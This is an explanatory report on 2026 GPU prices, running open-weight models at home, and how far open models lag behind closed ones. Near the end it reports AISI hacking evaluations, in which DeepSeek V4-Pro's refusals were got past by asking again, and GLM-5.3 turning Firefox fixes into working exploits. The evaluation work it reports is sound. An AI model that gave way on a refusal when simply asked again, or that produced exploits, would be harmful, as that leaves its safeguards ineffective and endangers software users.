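Short supply pushed prices up further. At one point in the autumn, TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* (2026) found that no big American retailer had the 5090 in stock and that only independent sellers did, many of them shipping from Asia. The cheapest card was $6,549, and one popular version cost $9,659. UNIAN's *RTX 5090 тепер коштує як ігровий ПК*, a Ukrainian report on similar increases in Germany, attributes part of the demand to companies buying gaming cards for AI work. If so, the 5090 is expensive partly because it is so useful for running models.

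The cost of memory chips explains only a small part of the increase. The 5090 has 32 GB, the equivalent of sixteen 2 GB chips. If GDDR7 had gone up by as many dollars per chip as standard PC memory, the card would cost about $630 more to make, but its price is $4,500 above launch. Even three times that added chip cost would explain less than half the difference. Kundu also reported that the price rises planned for early 2026 did not come from GDDR7, because NVIDIA and AMD had fixed their contract prices before the shortage. The scarcity of finished cards and what buyers will pay for them probably matter more. Card prices could therefore fall quickly if supply recovered, even while memory stayed expensive.

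### When prices might fall

TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise more slowly through 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecast increases of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two. Compounded, those increases would make this memory 8 to 31 percent more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. In its main scenario, TrendForce expects prices to fall from early 2028, but they could start falling in the last quarter of 2027 if server demand weakens sharply.

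The firm bases this on signs of weaker demand. High prices have put off buyers of consumer electronics, and Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders. New export rules and American voters' opposition to data centers may slow construction. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026) reports that new memory factories should open by 2028. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, describes a similar forecast from a Beijing consultancy, which expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027.

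Memory manufacturers disagree with TrendForce's forecast. Micron's chief executive said in September that supply would be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Digitec's *Trendforce* (2026) points out that the manufacturers are talking about the whole market, including HBM, whereas TrendForce's forecast covers ordinary DRAM. Memory can also stay in short supply while its price rises more slowly. But the two sides contradict each other about 2028, and predicting a shortage helps the manufacturers in price negotiations.

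None of these forecasts is for graphics cards. Tom's Hardware expects cheaper memory to take at least several months to reach consumers. NVIDIA's next generation of gaming cards may arrive before then, in 2027 or 2028 according to rumors, but those cards would need scarce memory too. Tom's Hardware's *Best Cyber Monday 2026 gaming GPU deals* (2026) found no real discounts on the 5090 and suggested that current prices might be the lowest for years.

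### Cheaper ways to get the memory

The next table ranks several alternatives to the RTX 5090 for running models at home, by price per gigabyte of memory. The RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti prices are holiday offers from Tom's Hardware's *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week* (2026) and *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti* (2026). The RTX 5060 Ti price is a median from Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026), and the DGX Spark price is from Engadget.

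| Hardware | Memory | Price in 2026 | Dollars per GB | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $6,500 (November) | 203 | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | $13,250 (early 2026) | 138 | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $1,799 (November) | 112 | 960 GB/s |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $1,199 (November) | 75 | 896 GB/s |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $1,695 (TechSpot's listing) | 71 | 936 GB/s |
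| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $805 (August) | 50 | 448 GB/s |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | $3,999 | 31 | just under 200 GB/s, from measured speeds |

Two RTX 5070 Ti cards together have as much memory as a 5090 and cost $2,398 at the sale price. The software can put half of a model's layers on each card, but every token must then pass through the first card before the second. For a single conversation, the pair therefore runs at about the speed of one 5070 Ti, which is about half the speed of a 5090. The owner also needs a computer with room and power for both cards.

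The RTX 3090 is six years old, and most buyers will find it used and out of warranty, but TechSpot lists it at $1,695, more than it cost new. It remains attractive because 24 GB of memory is still unusual on a gaming card and its memory bandwidth is close to the 5080's. Two provide 48 GB for about half the price of a 5090, though they draw up to 700 watts.

Machines with unified memory offer the most capacity for the money but the lowest speed. The DGX Spark has four times the memory of a 5090 at about three-fifths of the price. The shortage affects these machines too, and The Next Web reports that Apple raised Mac and iPad prices worldwide because of it.

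Buying a complete PC can also cost less than buying the parts separately. Early in 2026, when a 5090 cost around $4,000 on its own, Windows Central found a PC with one for $4,899.99, before a further 5 percent discount.

The alternative to buying a card is renting a data-center GPU by the hour. Stanford's Alpaca team paid at most $4.17 an hour for each of its A100s in 2023. At that rate, the price of a 5090 would pay for about 1,560 hours, which is an hour a day for more than four years or eight hours a day for about six and a half months. Renting therefore suits someone who fine-tunes a model occasionally, while anyone who keeps one running all day is better off buying. A renter can load and change any open weights, but the setup isn't fully private because the machine belongs to a company that can end the contract.

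For ordinary chat, the alternative to buying a card is a $20-a-month subscription to a closed model. At late-2026 prices, a 5090 costs as much as 27 years of that subscription. Few people could justify the card by the money it saves them, so most buyers would need to value privacy, control or the freedom to modify a model.

### How many people own a large card

Steam, the largest online store for PC games, surveys its users' hardware every month. BGR's *Are Any Nvidia GPUs Really Affordable In 2026?* (2026) reports that the RTX 5070 is the most common separate graphics card in the survey and the RTX 5060 the second, while TechRadar puts the older RTX 3060 first. The 5070 has 12 GB of memory, the 5060 has 8 GB and most 3060s have 12 GB, so none of them can hold a 17 GB model.

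Valve, which runs Steam, reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. If that number is still roughly the same, each percentage point in the survey represents about 1.3 million computers. Cards with 24 or 32 GB have nearly always been the most expensive of their generation, so their owners are probably no more than a few percent of Steam's users. That would be up to several million people, not counting Macs or machines that companies bought for work. Cards with 16 GB are more common, because NVIDIA has sold them for as little as $429.

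The shortage makes it harder for new people to buy a card, but it does not affect people who already own one. Someone who bought a 5090 for $2,250 in 2025 can run every new open-weight model that fits in its memory, paying only for electricity.

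## What one card can run: Qwen3.8-27B

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on August 14, 2026, under a license that lets anyone use, change and sell it. At 4 bits per weight, it fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, such as a six-year-old RTX 3090. On several of Alibaba's tests, it beats Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released that February.

At least two models of similar size have since matched or overtaken Qwen3.8-27B. In November the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion weights. It scored 48.2 on the programming test DeepSWE, compared with 42.2 for Qwen3.8-27B, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場*. On December 4 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is designed for local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B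 with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). In Alibaba's own tests it beat the company's previous dense model, presumably Qwen3.8-27B, on 10 of 12 benchmarks. It also beat Inkling 2 Mini on DeepSWE, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). Qwen4-35B-A3B may therefore be the strongest model that one gaming card can run, but outsiders have had only a day to test it, compared with almost four months for Qwen3.8-27B.

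### How it fits in 24 GB

A 17 GB file leaves 7 GB free on a 24 GB card. If the display and the software's working space take 1 GB of that, 6 GB remain for the key-value cache. That is enough for about 90,000 tokens, or 180,000 with the cache stored at 8 bits.

The cache is this compact because only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a full record of the conversation, with an entry for each token. The other 48 use a design called Gated DeltaNet, in which each layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. Going by the dimensions in Qwen's model card (the documentation that comes with the weights), each summary consists of 48 tables of 128 by 128 numbers. Across 48 layers that makes 37.7 million numbers, or about 75 MB at 16 bits, however long the conversation is. A fixed-size summary loses detail as the text gets longer, so the designers put one full-record layer after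 every three summary layers to let the model look up an exact name or figure.

The room for long conversations matters because Qwen3.8-27B writes out a lot of reasoning before it answers. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) initially used LM Studio's default limit of 8,192 tokens and found that the model spent them all thinking about mundane problems.

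### Alibaba's scores

The table gives results from the model card for Qwen3.8-27B, its predecessor from April 2026, and Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | Task | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Opus 4.6 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | changing real software projects | 53.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | working through a command line | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | writing a whole code project from a description | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
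| DeepSWE 1.1 | programming without human help | 13.3 | 42.2 | no score |
| QwenSWEBench | software engineering | 49.3 | 79.0 | 63.8 |
| CoWorkBench | long office tasks | 61.0 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | competition programming | 83.9 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | following exact instructions | 69.1 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard questions from many academic fields | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
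| OSWorld-Verified | operating a desktop computer | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 |

Qwen3.8-27B beats its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, on every benchmark listed and scores more than three times as high on DeepSWE. The predecessor was already strong for its size. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, relayed Qwen's claim that the model beat the company's earlier 397-billion-weight open model on all major coding tests. Its download is 55.6 GB, compared with 807 GB for the larger model.

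The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less reliable. Qwen3.8-27B leads on six of the ten tests for which both models have scores, but Alibaba wrote two of those six, QwenSWEBench and CoWorkBench. A third is SWE-bench Pro, where Alibaba corrected some faulty tasks and ran its own models on the corrected version, but used Anthropic's reported score for Opus 4.6. Qwen3.6-27B also matches Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, despite trailing it by 15 points on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that the two models were not tested under equally hard conditions. Outsiders wrote the other three tests, LiveCodeBench, IFBench and OSWorld-Verified, but Alibaba ran them. Qwen3.8-27B also beats Opus 4.6 on all the tests with images for which the model card has both scores. Opus 4.6 leads clearly on Humanity's Last Exam.

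### What compression costs

Qwen does not state what precision it used for these tests. It presumably used the published 16-bit weights, which no gaming card can hold, so a home user runs a slightly worse model than the one in the table.

The model appears to lose little quality when compressed to around 4 bits per weight. *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026), from the model-compression company ByteShape, reports that a version with 3.84 bits per weight kept 99.63 percent of the original's quality and a smaller one kept 98.72 percent. At 3.84 bits, 27 billion weights take about 13 GB, which fits on a 16 GB card with some room for the cache. If the same percentages held for SWE-bench Pro, the two versions would score 0.2 and 0.8 points below the original, which scored 8.2 points above its predecessor.

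Losses of that size are hard to measure. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* compares two 4-bit versions with the 16-bit original on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on two Chinese tests of academic knowledge. In four of the six comparisons, the compressed model scored higher, by up to 1.9 points. Compression adds no knowledge to a model, and the uploader attributes the differences to chance. Chance variation that large would also hide a real loss of about a point.

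The damage is easier to see in much smaller files. Bonsai 2, from the company PrismML, is a 7.2 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B in which each weight takes one of three values. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, ran it on an RTX 3090 and found it 1.8 times as fast as a 4-bit version. But on a test of routing requests, it got 12 of 47 cases right, against 19 for the 4-bit version, and the whole loss came from one field of the answer. With only 47 cases, the test is better evidence of a particular weakness than of how much ability the model lost overall.

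PrismML released a 5.9 GB version on November 24 that comes closer to the full model on programming tests, according to HeadTopics. In PrismML's demonstration, it ran offline and called tools 180 times to find a software bug, fix it and test the fix. A file that size fits on an 8 GB card such as the RTX 5060, and far more people own 8 GB cards than 24 GB cards.

### How long it thinks

Willison tested the 17 GB version, at the precision that home users run. It drew accurate boxes around two pelicans in a photograph. When Willison connected it to a coding agent (a program that lets a model read files and run commands), it explained how a large software project handled logins. It then wrote and tested a small conversion program that did exactly what Willison needed.

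Its main fault was slowness. The model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, writing 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of drawing. When asked for a circle, it reasoned for several minutes and produced an elaborate animation. Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second on a MacBook and a DGX Spark, which both have much slower memory than a gaming card, and recommended turning the reasoning down or off. But when Willison had the model write a tool for displaying the boxes, the version written with full reasoning worked on the first attempt, while the one without it put the boxes in the wrong place.

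Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests and is published by Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company (*Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*). As Willison noted at the time, this matched GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's faster closed models, and was one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. According to Raschka (2026), the company later replaced the index with a harder one, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 on this version.

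The next table shows the new score at each level of reasoning and the average time per task on rented servers, both from Artificial Analysis. The last column estimates the time on an RTX 3090, assuming 35 tokens a second, which a hobbyist's *Qwen3.6:27b Local Evaluation* measured on that card for the previous model at about 5 bits.

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Minutes per task, rented servers | Minutes per task, RTX 3090 (estimate) |
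|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high (default) | 20 | 28.8 | 53 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 | 42 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 | 38 |
| None | 10 | 13.3 | 21 |

Reasoning doubles the score, and most of the gain comes from the lowest reasoning setting. At the 80.6 tokens a second that one user measured, an RTX 5090 would take about 23 minutes per task at the default setting, slightly less than the rented servers. Not everyone gets that speed. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found severe software bottlenecks. The home estimates are also somewhat optimistic because they leave out the time spent processing input. Over the whole index, the model processed 77 input tokens for every token it wrote, although software can reuse much of that input from its cache.

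The newer mixture-of-experts models should be much quicker. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion weights for each token, a ninth as many as Qwen3.8-27B. But a typical 4-bit file takes 5.2 bits per weight, so the whole model would need nearly 23 GB. The owner of a 24 GB card would need a slightly smaller version to leave room for the cache.

### The lag behind closed models

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on one top gaming card match the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. It limited these models to about 28 billion weights, later raised to about 40 billion, which roughly correspond to cards with 24 and 32 GB at 4 bits per weight. It compared their scores and release dates with those of leading closed models on four measures: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, an early version of the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.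 Epoch's earlier estimate for open-weight models of any size was a lag of 5 to 22 months.

The calculation is easy to reproduce from Epoch's data. On July 29, 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that scored 71 on GPQA Diamond. The best closed model of September 2024 scored 62, and the best of December 2024 scored 75. The best closed models therefore passed 71 between those dates, 8 to 10.5 months before the small model reached it. The first four rows below show the results of this method for Epoch's four measures, and the last row shows the result for Qwen3.8-27B.

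| Open-weight model | Measure | Score | Closed record below it | Closed model above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA Diamond | 71 | 62 (September 2024) | 75 (December 2024) | 8 to 10.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MMLU-Pro | 81 | 77 (October 2024) | 84 (December 2024) | 8 to 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Artificial Analysis index | 53 | 52 (December 2024) | 55 (January 2025) | 6 to 8 |
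| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LMArena | 1,382 | 1,367 (October 2024) | 1,398 (December 2024) | 8 to 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | GPQA Diamond | 89.2 | 87 (July 2025) | 91.3 (February 2026) | 6 to 13 |

The range for Qwen3.8-27B is wide because Epoch's closed-model scores stop in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 may not have been the first closed model to pass 89.2. The row also mixes Epoch's figures with Alibaba's. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so Qwen3.8-27B's lead over the July 2025 record is about four answers, which could be luck.

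Qwen3.8-27B had still not caught up with Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam after six months, so its lag on those tests is longer. Willison thought it would have been competitive with the best closed models a year earlier. All of this fits a lag of between six months and a little over a year, which is close to what Epoch found in 2025.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Epoch warned that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Without cheating, a developer can write thousands of practice problems in the style of a well-known test, train the model on them, and publish whichever version scores best. The model's score then rises by more than its ability on unfamiliar work.

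Users argued about this on Qwen's Hugging Face page. One called the model "bench maxed" and complained that Qwen had raised the default reasoning effort without warning. The user said this improved the scores but made the model take longer, which the model card doesn't mention. Another replied that Opus 4.6 was also running at maximum effort. A third wrote that the model beat Opus 4.6 only on Alibaba's own tests, which is wrong, because it also won on LiveCodeBench, IFBench and OSWorld-Verified, which are not Alibaba's.

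Artificial Analysis adopted its new index after Alibaba had finished the model, so the index is better evidence. Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 on it, while the median for similar models is 11, so its advantage doesn't come only from practice on familiar tests. Inkling 2 Mini also scores 20, although it had beaten Qwen3.8-27B on many of the tests published with its release. Developers' own tables evidently exaggerate at least some of the differences between small models.

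Small models are also likely to know less. A model stores facts in its weights, and reasoning can't recover a fact that isn't there. Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers, penalizes invented ones and does not penalize declining to answer. The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model of the same generation, answered about 31 percent correctly, and that its rate of invented answers had risen from 23 to 40 percent since the previous version. Qwen3.8-27B has about a ninetieth as many weights and probably knows even less. Users can partly make up for this by giving it documents or a search engine, although outside searches reveal something about what they are working on.

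The gap is widest on long programming tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2 on DeepSWE, while Alibaba's figures put Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 75.2, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. Qwen3.8-Max, a larger model from the same team and generation, scored 69.3. One bad step can make an agent fail a long task, so a model that is slightly less reliable at each step will finish far fewer of them. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete 37 percent of 100-step tasks without an error, compared with 61 percent for one that is right 99.5 percent of the time.

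Small models are also improving quickly on these tasks, though unevenly. Qwen's 27-billion-weight model gained 29 points on DeepSWE between April and August, and at that pace a model of its size would have reached 75 by the end of the year. Three months later, Inkling 2 Mini scored only 6 points higher than the August Qwen model.

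## Open models too big for one card: Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

The open-weight models closest to the frontier have roughly 30 to 100 times as many weights as Qwen3.8-27B. Running one at full quality takes a data-center server or about $45,000 worth of Macs. Since October 2026, a gaming PC has also been able to run one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but only with heavy compression and at about five tokens a second.

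| Model | Weights published | Total weights | Used for each token | Size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB | eight B300 data-center chips |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 816 GB at 8 bits | two Mac Studios with 512 GB each |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 763 billion | 16 billion | 511 GB | 614 GB of GPU memory |

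All three are mixture-of-experts models that use 2 to 5 percent of their weights for each token, so they generate text quickly for their size.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and politicians in Washington soon drew it into their dispute over restricting open weights. The table compares K3 with Qwen3.8-27B and two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (released one week before K3) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (released five weeks before). The scores for K3 and the closed models come from Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*.

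| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2 | 67.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.8 | 43.5 | 44.5 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.2 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 84.3 | 84.8 | 83.0 | 85.0 |

K3 is a hundred times the size of Qwen3.8-27B. It scores almost the same at operating a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified), but 25 points higher on DeepSWE's long programming tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot had published, and ahead of Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered some of its scores, because they redirect certain requests to a weaker model. This happened on 35 percent of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, another programming test, on which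 K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35.

Moonshot publishes most of K3's weights at 4 bits. It simulated the rounding during the later stages of training so the model could adapt. This avoids much of the usual loss of quality, but because the weights are already compressed, home users can't shrink the download to a third of its size, as they do with Qwen3.8-27B. Eight B300s, NVIDIA data-center chips with 288 GB each, provide 2.3 TB, enough for the weights and some long conversations. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, says running K3 on consumer hardware is infeasible.

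Holding Kimi K3's weights alone would take 49 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $318,500. Machines with unified memory are cheaper. Hobbyists have linked 16 DGX Sparks, which together have 2 TB of memory and cost about $64,000. But a Spark's memory bandwidth is rated at only 273 GB a second, and generating each token requires reading about 55 GB of K3's weights. If the machines worked on each token one after another, they could produce at most about five tokens a second.

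### Muse Spark Open

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertised the model as one people could run on their desks. It needs two Apple Mac Studios, each with an M5 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory. According to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026), each starts at $22,299, so a pair costs $44,598. In March 2025, the previous Mac Studio with the same memory cost $9,499. Apple withdrew the 512 GB option in March 2026, during the memory shortage, and brought it back in late October at the higher price. The new price is $44 per gigabyte of memory, still about a fifth of the price per gigabyte on an RTX 5090.

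The Macs are also much faster than a Spark. Digital Trends gives their memory bandwidth as 1.2 TB a second. At 8 bits per weight, Muse Spark Open reads 42 GB for each token, which would limit machines working one after another to about 29 tokens a second. Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Apple measured more than 36 tokens a second with four Mac Studios. Apple must therefore have compressed the weights further, made the machines read their shares at the same time, or used a draft model. Four of these Macs cost $89,196.

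Compression could reduce the price. At 4.25 bits per weight, the model would take about 433 GB, which should fit on one 512 GB machine. It might also fit on two 256 GB machines. *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* (Pandey, 2026) found that two of these cost less than a single 512 GB machine. The pair still costs around three times as much as an RTX 5090.

### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a gaming PC

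The cheapest way to run a model of this size is to leave most of it outside the graphics card. Strata, a free program that Niko Veit released on September 24, 2026, first did this for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion weights. Williams (2026), in *AI On Your Gaming PC*, explains that Strata spreads the model over three kinds of storage:

- VRAM holds the experts that the model uses most often.
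- Main memory normally holds the complete set of experts.
- The computer's solid-state drive (SSD) holds a 29 GB lookup table, from which the model needs only a few entries at a time.

Veit's project reports 50 to 90 tokens a second on an RTX 5070 with 12 GB of VRAM. 新 (2026), in *GPT-4o級モデルが自宅のPCで動いた！ ローカルAIの常識を変える「Strata」*, ran an 84 GB model file at about 80 tokens a second on an RTX 4090 with 64 GB of main memory.

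DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is much larger but has a similar structure. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model on servers, lists 552 billion weights in the main network, 197 billion in lookup tables and about 14 billion in a draft model, which adds up to 763 billion. Each of the 40 layers has 384 experts and sends each token through 6 of them, plus one expert that every token uses.

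On October 24 Veit announced that Strata could run this model on a PC with 64 GB of main memory, using versions compressed with a method from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. According to ASCII.jp (2026), these versions average 1.75, 2 and 2.25 bits per weight, and the downloads are 239, 257 and 274 GB. Each additional quarter of a bit per weight adds about 17.5 GB, which implies 560 billion weights. That is close to the number of weights in the experts, so the averages evidently cover only the experts. At 2 bits per weight, the experts take about 140 GB, and the lookup tables and other parts take the remaining 117 GB.

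A PC with an RTX 5070 and 64 GB of main memory has 76 GB of graphics and main memory in total, which holds at most about half of the experts. Strata has to fetch the rest from the SSD when the model needs them, so it runs much more slowly than with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For each token the model uses 240 of its 15,360 experts, or about 2.2 GB of weights. Fetching half of those from an SSD that reads 5 GB a second would take 0.22 seconds. ASCII.jp reports 4 to 6 tokens a second, or 0.17 to 0.25 seconds per token.

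A model uses its experts unevenly, so keeping the most used ones in fast memory should reduce reads from the SSD. A trial lawyer in South Carolina measured this unevenness on a private server with eight used V100s, old data-center cards with 32 GB each. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer upgrades eight-V100 private AI server* reports that 38.7 percent of V4.1 Flash's experts did about 80 percent of the work. The lawyer stored those experts at 4 bits and the rest at 2, and got 150 to 180 tokens a second. The server keeps client documents in the office, which was its purpose, but the lawyer says the model is not as good as frontier models.

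At five tokens a second, a gaming PC writes a 300-token answer in a minute, about the pace of a slow reader. Long reasoning is too slow for conversation. Qwen3.8-27B used 25,499 tokens to draw a pelican, which would take 85 minutes at this speed. An eight-hour overnight run would produce 144,000 tokens, enough to summarize a set of documents or attempt a modest programming task. Turning the reasoning down helps. According to vLLM, DeepSeek found that settings of 60 to 80 out of 100 keep most of the accuracy with well under half the tokens.

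The people who compressed the model report that the 2-bit version matched the original's average score on three tests of mathematics, science and programming. This is surprisingly good, since a 2-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B chose a different token from the original 17.5 percent of the time. Larger models often lose less when compressed, but this one may still be worse at things the three tests don't measure, particularly long tasks where small errors add up.

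The memory for such a PC has also become expensive. At September 2026 contract prices, the chips in 64 GB of main memory cost about $1,500, up from less than $300 a year earlier. But many gaming PCs already have that much memory, and their owners need only the free disk space.

### How far behind the frontier the best open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. In a standard model of this kind, the predicted score is

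1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 percent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This allows comparisons between models that did not take the same tests, and it gives nobody the job of deciding how much each test should count.

The average difference on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. So 8 points looks like more than four months of progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the leading open models of April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 that November, and implies a lag of five to eight months. The scores are also uncertain, since Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 extends from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's.

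In July 2026, AISI used two kinds of test to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking an encryption scheme. A technically minded novice could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 would normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

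AISI's other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. No defenders were monitoring the network, so the results are better evidence of the models' relative skill than of their chances against a real company.

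The open models were cheaper to use. A full network run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. Making many attempts with a cheaper model may therefore make up for part of the difference in skill. The models' own safeguards were little obstacle. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

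AISI had put the lag at six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so by its measure open models were catching up. AISI cautioned that the trend might not last, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months on a separate index of cyber skills, where Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 led the open models. The lag may have grown again as open developers tried to match the April jump, or the two organizations' tests may differ.

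Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, took security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | July | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| ECI, average | May | best models since January | 4 |
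| ECI, preliminary | July | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| AISI, short tasks | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 |
| Public benchmarks | spring | several | 4 to 6 |
| AISI, network attack | July | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| Epoch's cyber index | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch's furniture assembly test | September | several | about 7 |
| Private benchmarks | spring | several | 8 to 10 |

The figures differ partly because the tests cover different things. scaling01 calculated both for Kimi K3 within days of its announcement, using the same method. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short programming problems, at which K3 excels. The ECI also included advanced mathematics, where K3 was still behind a closed model released seven months earlier. K3 was therefore about six weeks behind at the work that companies pay for and about five months behind in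 general.

Developers can also prepare for tests whose questions are public, or include those questions in the training data by accident. This is much harder with private tests. Across nine public and eight private benchmarks in spring 2026, the lag was nearly twice as long on the private ones. Closed developers can prepare for public tests too, so the difference suggests that open developers do so more, or have less data of other kinds to learn from.

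The private figure may be somewhat too high. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often use another company's copy of the model, and these copies sometimes have faults that lower the scores. The lag behind what the laboratories have internally is longer than any estimate in the table, because the estimates all count from the date a closed model became public. Anthropic's staff, for example, had been using a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

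All these figures compare today's open models with past closed models. In July scaling01 also looked ahead, estimating that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027, about 9 to 11 months after its announcement. That estimate assumes existing trends continue.

The private tests and AISI's network attack are probably the best guides to difficult, unfamiliar work, and they suggest a lag of seven to ten months. For routine programming, the lag may be only a month or two. Someone running a 2-bit copy at home is further behind by an unknown amount.

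### Whether developers will keep publishing

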